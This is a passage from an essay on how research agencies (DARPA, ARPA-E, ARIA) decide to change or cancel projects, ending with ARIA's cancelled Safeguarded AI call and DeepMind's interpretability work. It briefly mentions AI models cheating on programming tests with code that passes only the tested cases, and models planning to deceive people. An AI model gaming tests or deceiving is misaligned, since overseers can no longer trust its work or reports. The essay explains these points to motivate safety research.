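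*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of five years of research, analysed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. It concluded that such tests were still fairly rare and hardly drew on psychology or social science. Since the XAI program had insisted on both, the field seems to have kept studying explainable AI without fully adopting the program's methods. The five years overlap with the program, so some of the papers may have come from it.

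The evidence therefore suggests that the field continued with other funding, although it cannot show what each team did. Someone could check by comparing what the 11 team leaders published in the three years before 2021 with what they published in the three years after. Their work may well have changed little. DARPA employs none of the researchers, so it can end a program easily but does not decide what they do next.

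A manager can move effort more directly than an end date does by changing course in the middle of a program. Elliott told Statecraft that one of his programs had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods for finding causes and effects in text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of that system with a language model adapted to the task, which worked as well or better on the first attempt. He counts this as a technical failure because he had not foreseen how fast the field would move, but he also responded promptly to a decisive finding. With only an end date, the team would have kept improving the old system until the money ran out.

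### The programs that began in 1991

*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) reports a Potomac Institute study of how often DARPA's work reaches the armed forces. The study is old and DARPA paid for it, but it has the unusual strength of following every program in its sample, whatever the outcome. Of the 18 programs, all begun in fiscal 1991, 12 (67 percent) had handed something over. The researchers had expected about a quarter to do so. Nine of the 18 were either programs meant to get a technology into military use quickly or partnerships in which companies shared the cost, and both kinds made a hand-over more likely. Without those nine, the rate was 56 percent.

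The researchers counted a hand-over once a major military development program adopted the technology, even if no soldier had used it. They also rated the importance of each result themselves, and put none of the 12 in their top category. More importantly, a high hand-over rate does not show whether DARPA stopped the other programs in time. One of them worked on a fuel cell for unmanned submarines, which DARPA and industry abandoned after about six years. Richardson remarks that the agency finds it very hard to know when to persist with a technology and when to stop. Records from ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy, are more informative about cancelled projects.

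Three of the six programs without a hand-over had no clear objective, no plan for handing anything over and little interest from the armed forces. Heilmeier's questions should have exposed these problems before the work began, so either nobody pressed for answers or the leadership accepted weak ones.

The bigger successes that DARPA's admirers usually cite, such as the internet and stealth aircraft, prove little about its way of managing research, because people remember them and forget most of the other programs. Richardson put DARPA's spending over its first forty years at about $60 billion, and rated only 6 of some 125 products as having dramatically changed how the armed forces operate. Other organisations contributed to most of DARPA's successes, and nobody knows how much later the internet would have come without DARPA.

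Some of the famous work also predates parts of the model. The network that became the internet linked its first four computers in 1969, several years before Heilmeier became director. Elliott's favourite example is Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of the mouse, word processing and video calls. Elliott says DARPA backed Engelbart when everyone else in computing thought he was a lunatic. That may be a good argument for funding unusual people, but we can learn little from it about phases and milestones.

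### What turnover costs

When managers leave, the agency loses much of what it knew about their programs, and their successors often care more about starting their own. Companies and program managers complained of this to the Potomac researchers. The agency's records did not make up for the loss. The researchers searched closely for the results of the 1991 programs and found that their own earlier list of DARPA's successes had missed half of them.

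A change of director can be as damaging as a change of manager. SPEAKeasy, one of the 1991 programs, developed a radio whose software let it do the work of several radios. The radio exceeded expectations in a military exercise in 1996. Six months later, a new DARPA director decided that the agency should leave the field and took back the last 30 months of funding. The Army said it had no money for the radio. The Air Force wanted a finished product, but eventually kept some work going on a small budget. Then the program's manager happened to mention it to a Pentagon official at a retirement ceremony. The official was enthusiastic, and the Pentagon later based a joint radio program for all the services largely on SPEAKeasy's technology.

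When Richardson told this story in 2001, it looked like a false stop that luck had reversed. But in 2011, after years of delays and rising costs, the Pentagon cancelled the joint program's main vehicle radio. The technology was good enough to spread to other radios, but the military program built on it went badly enough to weaken the case for persistence.

Defenders of turnover reply that it brings in people who know the latest science. They could add that a newcomer has no earlier choice to defend, an advantage that Boulding and colleagues found in their experiments on failing products. New managers' lack of attachment leads them to neglect good work, but it also makes bad work easier to end. Richardson recommends keeping managers for the expected length of their programs, which would protect continuity but give up much of this advantage. It would also be hard to arrange, since XAI took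 nearly five years from Gunning's briefing to its end. Better records would protect continuity with fewer drawbacks. XAI continued under a new manager, and a Pentagon page, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), names Matt Turek as its leader.

### Measurement, customers and managers

Milestones can push teams towards whatever is easiest to measure. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that XAI's teams could have scored explanations quickly and cheaply by computer. But they argue that an explanation works only if it helps a person, so they accepted slower and noisier experiments. Early deadlines cause a related problem. Richardson cites a 1999 warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that DARPA tended to press for demonstrations before the technology was ready.

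DARPA relies on good managers to change milestones that turn out to measure the wrong thing, but a manager who can change any milestone can also save any team from being cut. Someone outside the program could approve any loosening of a milestone and record the reason, as with Foghorn's price target. Some research has no useful milestones because nobody can yet describe what success would look like. That research probably belongs with a more patient funder.

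DARPA also has a built-in customer in the Defense Department, which Elliott describes as having a very large budget, and few other funders can copy that advantage. He also thinks a clear mission helps managers decide which risks to take. He says people involved in a short-lived homeland security version of DARPA blame its collapse largely on the lack of a clear mission.

The military does not always buy what DARPA develops, even though it is DARPA's customer. Another 1991 program cut the price of diamond for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but the military would have had to redesign most of its systems to use it, and declined. Asking for a committed buyer at the outset would have avoided this, but the Defense Science Board advised against making that a general rule because military buyers tend to want solutions to their immediate problems. A funder could instead ask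 at each milestone who would use the result and what they would have to change.

The model also depends heavily on its managers. According to Elliott, DARPA looks for people with big ideas, drive and the ability to communicate, and has traditionally given little weight to management experience. Many recruits come from universities and have never managed anything large. He says it took him too long to learn how much of the job was getting people to work together. He also took on too much, and says things slip when a manager has eight programs to run and fourteen technologies to hand over.

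Managers' short terms make this worse. A manager who expects to leave in four to six years starts thinking about the next program as soon as the leadership approves the last one. Richardson also heard that choosing proposals and negotiating contracts could take up to a year, a large part of a four-year stay. The deadline discourages managers from prolonging old work, but it also encourages them to start more new work than they can monitor, so they may miss a decisive finding.

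Elliott proposes training as the remedy, and he has helped set up a course for people who want to run such programs. His account also suggests a limit on how many programs one manager should run. He argues that DARPA too often relies on "magic", assuming that talented people with large budgets will produce great things without much attention to how the institution works. He wants the agency to write down its principles, including how much risk it intends to take, and regularly check its procedures against them.

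## ARPA-E: what the records of changed and cancelled projects show

The 18 DARPA programs from 1991 are too few to show how often such an agency changes projects or ends them early. ARPA-E, which applies much of DARPA's model to energy research, provides better evidence because it gave outside researchers its internal records. The records included managers' quarterly ratings of each project and any changes to its budget, schedule and milestones.

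Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. The National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E* quotes the report that accompanied the law, in which legislators wanted the director to set milestones, start projects quickly, and be equally quick to end or reshape any that missed them. The law, *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* in the US Code (2019), makes the director responsible for ending programs that are not achieving their goals. Program directors, the equivalent of DARPA's program managers, are responsible for recommending when to restructure or end a project. They serve renewable terms of up to three years. Congress also required the Department of Energy to seek an outside evaluation of ARPA-E after six years, including a recommendation on whether the agency should continue.

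ARPA-E's programs last about three years, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project at the start, because Congress might give it nothing the following year. A DARPA team's work can lapse between phases, but someone has to act to stop an ARPA-E project before its end date.

A former acting director argues in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology) that fixed terms help staff take risks because they aren't competing with one another for promotion. That should also give them less career reason to protect a failing project.

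### Ratings and revisions

The National Academies published the evaluation that Congress had asked for, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, in 2017. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, consultants to the evaluation, analysed the 234 projects that had ended by December 2015. ARPA-E's awards averaged $2.3 million, and their planned lengths ranged from six months to four years.

Each team reported every quarter and met its program director, who rated the project green, yellow or red. Green meant the project was on track, yellow meant the team had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it had missed go/no-go milestones and might not recover. Teams also rate themselves, and ARPA-E (2024) warns new teams that its own rating may differ. Of all the quarterly ratings, 55 percent were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. But 39 percent of projects were rated red at least once, and only 9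 percent were green every quarter.

Congress had told ARPA-E to end projects quickly, but on average the agency added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule. An award of $2.3 million over two and a half years pays for about $460,000 of work every six months, which is more than the agency added, so teams probably covered part of the extension by spending more slowly.

Program directors also changed projects' milestones. They added or deleted at least one in at least 45 percent of projects, and in 17 percent they did so at least once a year. The true figures for all changes are higher, because the agency's database often missed changes to a milestone's target or date. A director might lower, postpone or drop a milestone that a team had missed because it was too ambitious, or make later milestones harder for a team that was meeting them easily. The database therefore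 could not reliably show whether a project had gone from red to green because its research had improved or because its director had lowered the target. The National Academies concluded that a proper analysis would need a detailed record of why each milestone changed. Recording the old target, the new one and a sentence of explanation would take an agency very little effort.

### How many projects ended early

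By September 2015 ARPA-E had cancelled 25 of the 440 projects it had funded, or about 6 percent. Companies had led 18 of them and universities the other seven. (One chapter of the assessment describes all 440 as completed, which cannot be right if only 234 had ended by December.)

This rate underestimates the share of projects the agency eventually cancels, because many of the 440 were still running and could yet be cancelled. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's website listed 210 completed and 25 cancelled projects in August 2016, so the agency had cancelled about 11 percent of the projects that had ended. That figure is probably too high, because cancelled projects end sooner than others and so make up too large a share of the endings at a young agency. The eventual rate for projects of that period was probably between the two.

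All but three of the cancelled projects were rated red in their final quarter. But a red rating did not automatically lead to cancellation, and the agency had no fixed rule, such as ending any project after two red quarters in a row. That rule would have been much harsher than the program directors were. About 39 percent of projects had a red quarter, and two-thirds of red quarters were followed by another, so the rule would have ended roughly a quarter of all projects.

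Some of those would probably have been false stops. After a red quarter, a project had a 66 percent chance of being red again in the next, a 29 percent chance of being yellow and a 5 percent chance of being green. If each rating depended only on the one before, a red project would have a 26 percent chance of being red a year later, a 46 percent chance of being yellow and a 28 percent chance of being green. These figures are too optimistic, because they leave out projects that ended and count projects as recovered when their directors had lowered the target. But even if only a third of the recoveries to yellow or green were genuine, about one in four of the projects that the rule ended would have recovered. The National Academies defended the directors' discretion on similar grounds, giving the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months.

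The records also offer some evidence on whether new decision-makers find it easier to stop a project, as they did in the experiments by Boulding and colleagues. About 70 percent of the projects changed program director at least once. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant relationship between a change of director and either early cancellation or a final rating of green or red. This gives some reassurance that turnover doesn't damage projects, but it is a weak test of whether new directors are readier to stop them, because few projects were cancelled and those that ended early had less time to change directors. Differences in project length may also explain why projects that changed director were more likely to file a patent application. The analysis adjusted for planned length, but projects that ran over had more time both to change directors and to file.

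### What the shortened projects produced

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, describe ARPA-E's powers as real options, meaning rights to abandon, shrink or expand a project as the agency learns more about it. They found that staff often changed projects, especially their schedules, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Reacting to poor performance did not necessarily mean cutting the project, since a late project may need an extension.

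Projects were less likely to produce short-term research outputs if staff had cut their budget or schedule. Staff may have been able to tell which projects were going badly, or researchers may have produced less because they had less money and time. Goldstein and Kearney partly addressed the second explanation by comparing the cut projects with others that ended up a similar size. For example, a project cut from three years to two would be compared with other projects that lasted two years.

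However, a project cut after two of its three planned years isn't comparable to one planned for two years. A team with three years might spend the first building equipment, the second running experiments and the third writing papers and patent applications. If the agency ends its funding after two years, the team may have no papers or patent applications, while a team that planned for two years would already have published. Cutting the project would then lower its output even if the staff had chosen it at random. The finding is consistent with the staff having good judgement, but it would probably be much the same if their judgement were poor.

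An agency could estimate how often it cancels projects worth finishing by letting a few of them continue. Suppose the staff want to end 20 projects in a year. The agency could pick five at random and fund them to their planned end. If each had $700,000 left to spend, this would cost $3.5 million, a little over 1 percent of ARPA-E's annual budget at the time of the assessment. One year's trial would provide little evidence, because even if a third of the projects were worth finishing, there would be about a 13 percent chance that all five would fail. Repeating the trial for several years would give a more useful estimate. The National Academies thought it would be extremely difficult to create a control group for participants in a government program, but they were considering how to study the effect of changing milestones. A lottery among projects already due for cancellation may be easier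 to defend.

Short-term output is also a poor measure of what ARPA-E is meant to achieve. In an interview about another of her studies, Goldstein told Federal News Network that she used patents as a stand-in for innovation because lower costs and new products take time to appear. A project that leads to a breakthrough may produce no more papers in its first three years than an ordinary one.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research more productive when the funder also takes large risks at the start. ARPA-E does take such risks. About half of its projects would not have been funded if it had chosen the proposals with the highest review scores. In a separate paper on how the agency selects projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that program directors favoured proposals on which experts disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance.

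How much an agency saves by funding risky projects and stopping some early depends on how accurately it chooses which to stop. Suppose it funds ten projects at $1 million a year each for three years, and one of them would succeed. Running them all costs $30 million. If a review after the first year ends six of the nine failures and keeps the good project, the cost falls to $18 million. But if the review also has a one in three chance of ending the good project, the average cost per success rises to $26 million. Once that chance passes about 43 percent, each success costs more on average than it would with no review. ARPA-E's records show how often its staff stopped a project, but nobody knows how often they stopped one that would have succeeded.

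### A magnetic film at General Electric

The National Academies studied one cancelled project in detail. General Electric (GE) wanted to shrink the magnetic parts in power converters by building up a thick film from vaporised magnetic and insulating materials. Power converters change electricity from one form to another in devices such as solar inverters and electric cars, and the magnetic parts are usually their largest components. ARPA-E awarded GE $811,520 for work from January 2011 to July 2012.

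The plan assumed that GE's film-deposition machine worked well. It did not, and by the time the team got it working, the project was too far behind to catch up. GE missed its milestones, and the cost of solving the technical problems turned out to be about twice what it had expected. GE told ARPA-E about the trouble with the machine, but they found no solution that fitted the time and money available. ARPA-E's team was closely involved, but its expertise was in semiconductor devices and the problem was with materials. After 15 months GE and ARPA-E agreed to stop, three months early and with some of the award unspent (about $130,000, if GE had been spending at a steady rate).

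The National Academies considered the project a success in several ways because it had brought the technology closer to practical use and had ended without wasting further effort. They also thought that more time and advice from a materials expert might have helped. GE reviewed and approved the account before publication, which may have made it more favourable. Stopping seems reasonable given what both sides knew, but it came after roughly five-sixths of the project's time had passed. A milestone requiring a working machine within three months might have prompted the same discussion a year earlier. Teller's advice to attempt the hardest part first might not have helped, because the planners had not realised that the machine would be a hard part.

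Three projects that ARPA-E did not cancel show why a stricter policy would also have had drawbacks. Smart Wires, a small company, was developing devices that steer electricity between transmission lines when the partner writing its software left. ARPA-E met the team and rewrote every milestone that involved the software. A utility later reported that the devices had run continuously for 21 months, and the company doubts that it would exist without the agency. If ARPA-E had enforced the original milestones, it might have ended a promising project because a partner left.

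Stanford University researchers developed a surface that could cool buildings and cars without electricity. They did not achieve the early cost reductions that ARPA-E expected, but the National Academies credited them with changing how engineers understand the limits of such systems. A kill criterion based only on cost could have ended the work before it had that effect.

Flexibility worked out less well for Agrivida, a biotechnology company that received about $6.6 million over five years to develop crops containing enzymes that would make them easier to turn into fuel. The results were promising, so the program director arranged extra money for field trials. The trials produced the data that potential partners wanted, but no significant market for the fuel developed, and the company turned to animal nutrition. Agrivida could have been rated green every quarter and still lacked a market,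 because its technical milestones did not measure demand.

### What the agency's funding led to

In 2017 the National Academies found signs that ARPA-E was making progress towards its goals, but thought it too early to expect the agency to have reached them, because new energy technologies take a long time to mature. Four of the 63 electricity storage projects that ARPA-E funded up to 2014 had led to a company with a product on the market by the end of 2015, and it was unclear whether all four products were the ones ARPA-E had funded.

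ARPA-E does better in studies of patents and papers. *Fact of the Week* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti found ARPA-E projects five times more likely than other Department of Energy research to produce both a patent and a scientific publication. This partly reflects the kind of work each office funds. Basic research tends to produce papers and applied research patents, so an agency working between them has an advantage on a measure that requires both.

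ARPA-E had given $2.6 billion to more than 1,000 projects by March 2021, according to ITIF (2021). Of these, 177 had attracted over $4.9 billion from private investors, and 88 teams had formed companies. These totals do not show how much the investors would have spent without ARPA-E's funding.

A 2020 study in *Nature Energy* by Goldstein and colleagues followed 25 startups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 and compared them with 1,262 others. The funded companies patented more, but they did not do significantly better as businesses than similar clean-technology startups. In Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, an agency spokesperson objected that the study left out startups that had grown from university research the agency had sponsored. Goldstein thought the result mattered because critics assume that risky public projects will do worse than safer ones, and she had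 not found that.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of stopping projects early. ARPA-E also chooses unusual proposals, pays for the work and advises teams on how to sell it, and any of these could explain why its companies patent more. To learn whether its cancellations were right, the agency would have to follow the cancelled teams for perhaps ten years and see whether anyone else funded the same idea and made it work. By then the program directors who recommended the cancellations would almost certainly have left.

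## ARIA: the cancelled £18m call in Safeguarded AI

ARPA-E's records show how often its staff stopped projects, but not how they made any particular decision. In November 2025, a manager at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) publicly explained how he had decided to cancel an £18 million grant competition in his own program.

A 2022 Act of Parliament created ARIA to fund high-risk research, using DARPA as a model. In *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, Grove (2026) reports that ARIA's first budget was £800 million over five years from January 2023, and that the government has since promised £1.2 billion over the next four years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says the agency usually hires Programme Directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension. Each director designs a program in a neglected field, selects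 the teams, and can redirect or end their work. ARIA believes the fixed term forces directors to cut projects that aren't working.

### What the £18 million was for

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program. He thought the usual safety tests gave too little assurance. Testers who find no harmful answers have still learned little about the situations they did not try.

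*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the program's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" instead. Suppose an AI system is meant to help balance an electricity grid. Engineers, helped by AI, would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as safe. Another AI would then train a controller and search for a proof that the controller meets that statement in every situation the model allows. A program simple enough for people to verify would check the proof, and the engineers would use the controller only if the proof held. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the grid model, so people have to be able to read and audit that model.

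The program had three technical areas. TA1 was to build the mathematical language and software tools, and TA3 was to try the approach in real industries. TA2, the machine learning part, was to adapt leading AI models so that they could write these mathematical models, reason from them, prove that a plan was safe and train the controllers. Its purpose was to answer the objection that AI with safety proofs could never compete with ordinary AI.

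Dalrymple originally divided TA2 into several parts, but later decided to fund it as one award to one organisation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for the first phase, explains that people could misuse the results if the work succeeded, so ARIA wanted a single body with excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to serve the public. It ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts, although either could set up a separate non-profit. This made sense for security, but it left ARIA with an all-or-nothing decision. With only one team, ARIA could not have compared several and dropped the weaker ones, as DARPA can.

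### From the first thesis to the cancellation

Dalrymple published the first version of the thesis in February 2024. On 2 April 2025 ARIA invited bids for Phase 1, in which up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months developing a full proposal. On 25 June it opened Phase 2, the competition for the £18 million. The deadline was 1 October, and the winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

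In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple says that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He stresses that he was relying on a trend across four or five models, not on any one of them. He had come to think that ARIA would probably fund none of the applicants, because many of the abilities it would be paying for would soon appear in other organisations' models anyway.

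Dalrymple still planned to finish the selection. He says it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon it so close to the deadline. Then he mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Once Dalrymple realised this was a real option, he quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, who agreed too. The interview gives no exact dates.

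### A decision without a written trigger

Nothing in this account suggests that ARIA was applying a rule. The first thesis sets out the aims of TA2 but names no result that would end the work. In the Phase 1 call, ARIA warned that it might fund "zero teams", but only if it could not become confident enough in any of them. It cancelled for a different reason, which would have applied to an excellent team as well. Dalrymple was surprised to learn that he could stop, which suggests that no one had written a kill criterion to cover that case.

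ARIA had come close to writing a kill criterion. In both calls, it asked applicants to propose a measure for each of TA2's four technical goals, establish how well existing tools already did on it, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. So ARIA had foreseen the progress that led it to cancel the £18m call, and had asked applicants to plan for it. But it had apparently not decided how much general progress would make the grant pointless.

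Suppose ARIA had collected 100 safety proofs of the kind TA2 was meant to produce in April 2025, and had written, "If a model anyone can buy completes 60 of these by 1 September, we will not award the grant." Someone could have run the test in a few days. ARIA would have been judging progress on the work it was about to pay for, and applicants would have known from the start what might end the competition.

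Without a kill criterion, the decision depended on what a few people said to one another. Dalrymple admitted that a competition in his own program would probably produce no winner. Rowstron had joined ARIA in June 2025, after the Phase 1 call, so he had no part in designing TA2 and no earlier decision of his own to defend. This fits Boulding and colleagues' finding about new decision-makers, though it is a single anecdote. Gur could approve the change immediately. The change was also easier because ARIA had not yet signed a contract for the £18 million and Dalrymple had another use for the money.

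The authority to cancel was not enough. ARIA hires its directors to make such decisions, yet Dalrymple was still following the timetable until a colleague questioned it. An agency could avoid relying on luck by requiring a director to state in writing, before each call opens and again before it closes, whether the agency would launch it today.

Asking that question in June might have saved applicants up to 14 weeks of work. If the four or five models that changed Dalrymple's mind came out at even intervals, two or three of them had appeared before Phase 2 opened. It is debatable whether ARIA cancelled the call late, because two or three surprising models are weaker evidence than four or five, and a director who cancelled after each surprise would finish very little.

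### Would the capabilities have arrived anyway?

General Electric's magnetic film project and Foghorn ended because of problems with the work itself. TA2 had not started, and its chances of success may have been as good as ever. Dalrymple's argument was about what would happen without it. To use made-up dates, if he had first expected an ARIA-funded team to develop these abilities by the end of 2027 and AI companies to do so by the end of 2030, the £18 million would make them available three years sooner. If he later expected the companies to develop them by the spring of 2028, the gain would be only a few months.

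His evidence for the new forecast was indirect. The METR results that ARIA cites measure software research and development. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann adds a later example that also supports the forecast. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. Progress in programming makes progress in writing formal proofs more likely, since a computer can check the results of both. It is weaker evidence that a model could describe a power grid correctly. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the description, but it can't detect whether the description omits something important about the grid.

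TA2 was also supposed to create a secure, publicly minded organisation, which better commercial models do not provide. The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, partly addresses this by attributing a later change to AI progress that had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not be made openly available. One careful organisation cannot contain abilities that others are releasing, but it could still have developed them more carefully than others do, and ARIA has not said who should do that now.

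The argument that the work will happen anyway also needs limits, because a funder could use it to cancel almost any AI research. It is most convincing where companies have their own reasons to do the work and will release the results in a usable form. It applies fairly well to the proof-writing part of TA2, because companies want models that are good at mathematics and code. They have less reason to work out how a model's description of a hospital or a water system should represent what is unknown about it.

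### What applicants lost, and where the money went

In the Phase 2 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for full proposals of 30 to 50 pages, of which up to 40 could be about how the new organisation would govern itself. Applicants needed at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders, and ideally letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded. ARIA had paid the Phase 1 teams to prepare their proposals, at an average of £200,000 each if five teams shared the full amount. Other applicants had to cover their own costs.

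Early cancellation was still better for these applicants than ARIA's original plan, which would have put them through review and perhaps interviews for a grant it would probably not award. But ARIA may have missed some useful information. It had asked every applicant how their results would hold up against general progress in AI, and if it cancelled before the deadline, it decided without reading most of the answers. It could have asked for a two-page reply to that question alone before deciding.

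Ammann says the £18 million went to the tools in TA1. Progress that makes a specialised model redundant can make a tool more valuable, because better models can be used to do more with it. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models with these tools. A model can sometimes cheat on an ordinary programming test by writing code that works only for the cases tested, but cheating is much harder when a checker requires a proof covering every case.

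ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) gives some idea of who received the money. Between April and June 2026, ARIA extended its agreements with HASH, Ink & Switch, Galois and two Topos organisations by a total of about £11.8 million. HASH was already part of Safeguarded AI, and the others do related work. The list doesn't show which program paid for each extension, so some of the money may have come from outside Safeguarded AI.

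Cancelling one part of a program can leave gaps in the others. Under the old timetable, the TA2 organisation would have approved the requirements for the new tools in May 2026 and taken over their maintenance in the autumn of 2027. Ammann now lists maintenance among the program's open questions.

The money also stayed within Safeguarded AI. Keeping it there probably makes directors more candid, since a director who would lose £18 million by admitting that a project was unnecessary has a reason to keep quiet. But neither Dalrymple nor Ammann mentions considering whether the money could do more good in another of ARIA's programs, which a portfolio review would have covered.

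### The program after May 2026

By the end of April 2026 ARIA had cancelled another competition, the £8.4 million second phase of TA3, which was meant to fund applications in industries such as energy and transport. It let the existing projects from the £5.4 million first phase run to their scheduled end, and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. Dalrymple became an adviser after almost three years as director, and Ammann, who had worked on the program since before it began, succeeded him.

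Ammann's thesis gives a second reason for the changes, which Dalrymple did not mention in the November interview. One hope in the first thesis was that a successful demonstration would help persuade the world to use the most advanced AI only inside gatekeepers. Dalrymple thought governments and companies might agree to this if it would take less than 15 years and preserve more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Ammann writes that a timely agreement has become less likely, and that the program will concentrate on making society more resilient. In November ARIA had said that it still believed in the vision as strongly as before. Six months later it had set aside the most ambitious part, so the earlier explanation was candid about how the decision came about but incomplete.

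The program now starts with cybersecurity. An earlier DARPA program, led by ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, showed that software mathematically proven correct could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter. Writing the proofs took too much labour for large systems, and Ammann hopes that AI can do most of it. Cybersecurity should also produce results sooner than work on power grids would, which matters because the program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

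ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the latest funding call describes a plan for teams to work in eight-week sprints while a separate group tries to break into what they have built. ARIA will review applications every quarter, and may make no awards, pause the call or close it early. An attack every few weeks should reveal a failing approach much sooner than an annual report would. The page does not specify how many failures would end a team's funding.

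The second thesis contains no stopping criterion either, and its definition of success is looser. Dalrymple had wanted a demonstration, in at least one field, that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Ammann wants "credible proof points" on important systems, and expects the most consequential applications to come from other people after the program ends. She lists questions to keep revisiting, such as whether to open another call in 2027, but doesn't say which answers would lead ARIA to do less. ARIA could use the sprints to set a criterion, for example by deciding now not to open the 2027 call if the attackers are still breaking most of the verified systems at the end of March.

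Even Safeguarded AI's end date may not be firm. ARIA's list of planned contracts includes a £10 million call, shared between Safeguarded AI and another program, Scaling Trust, for work lasting 48 months from December 2026. The longer projects may all belong to Scaling Trust, but any that belong to Safeguarded AI would continue for about three years after that program's planned end.

### Reviews and spending across the agency

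ARIA is trying to make decisions like this one more routine. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) says the agency introduced an annual evaluation of its programs that year, to judge the strength of the portfolio and guide future investment. ARIA also set benchmarks for comparing the progress and speed of individual projects. The report's summary doesn't say what result would lead ARIA to cut a program, or whether the evaluation has led it to cut any. ARIA had approved 15 programs by March 2026, few enough to compare them all in a few days.

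ARIA may be making a similar change to Forecasting Tipping Points, its program to develop early warnings of abrupt changes in the climate. It planned to open a second call, worth £13.45 million, in September 2026 to "pivot funding" and strengthen collaboration between teams so that the program progresses towards its goal. The list is a forecast, not a commitment, and includes no explanation of what, if anything, had gone wrong.

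In 2025–26 ARIA spent £152.3 million, about 17 percent less than the £183.9 million that Parliament had authorised. The agency says it does not aim to spend its full budget, because it adjusts funding during the year as evidence comes in, and that this flexibility helps it get value for money. The principle is sound because a manager who must spend the whole budget by the end of March has little reason to cancel anything in January.

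But the underspend is poor evidence that ARIA stops things. The TA2 grant would have started in early 2026, so at a steady rate of spending it would explain only about £2.3 million of that financial year's £31.7 million gap. ARIA was also still growing. It had spent just £30.7 million the year before, and young programs often take longer than planned to sign contracts and hire people. An agency that wanted to show that it was flexible could publish how much of its underspend came from work it had stopped and how much from work that started late.

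### Who can judge whether ARIA was right?

George Freeman, a former science minister who supported ARIA's creation, told Grove that the agency must answer to ministers and Parliament for its strategy and performance. He wants its chair and board to explain themselves to parliamentary committees, but does not want ministers to control the agency. He objects that the founding law lets ARIA avoid ministerial review for its first ten years. ARIA replies that it is the most transparent research funder in Britain because it publishes its calls and a summary of every project. It also submits audited accounts to Parliament each year, but auditors check whether an agency spent its money properly, not whether it backed or stopped the right research.

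Terence Kealey, a former university vice-chancellor who writes about research policy, goes further, complaining that politicians accepted DARPA's reputation without much scrutiny and set up ARIA without trying to weigh costs against benefits. He also worries that grants to private companies replace research those companies would have paid for themselves. This worry resembles Dalrymple's reason for cancelling TA2, since both concern what would have happened without the money.

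Pippy James, now ARIA's deputy chief executive, told Grove that the agency will judge its progress by the research communities it creates, the technologies that emerge and the investment that follows. She counted 15 companies created through ARIA and nine others that had opened a UK headquarters after working with it. These figures don't show whether ARIA was right to cancel the £18 million TA2 call, since they would look just as good if the cancellation had been a mistake.

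A more direct check would be to test Dalrymple's prediction that many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The Phase 2 call named four technical goals and the date by which the winner would have finished, so at the end of 2027 ARIA could ask an independent group to test how well ordinary commercial models do on each goal. Poor results would show that the forecast behind the decision was wrong, though they would not prove that the cancelled team would have done better. The check would be much more convincing if ARIA published the tests and the pass marks before then.

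## Google DeepMind: the team that stepped back from sparse autoencoders

A team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cut back its main line of research after a much simpler method beat it in a test. This was eight months before Dalrymple cancelled ARIA's £18 million call, expecting other organisations' models to do the work anyway. The DeepMind team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does from its internal workings. In its published accounts, the team mentions no kill criterion or end date, but it explains unusually fully why it changed course.

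### What the team had invested in

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers, and stores each concept as a pattern across many numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover these patterns. It rewrites the activations as a sum:

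x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. There may be tens of thousands of features. Training pushes the sum toward x while keeping almost all the z values at zero, so that only a few features explain any piece of text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

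If the features matched the model's real concepts, people might be able to detect a model planning to deceive them by checking which features were active. Early results were encouraging. In 2023, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small models, and others soon applied the method to models as large as GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*).

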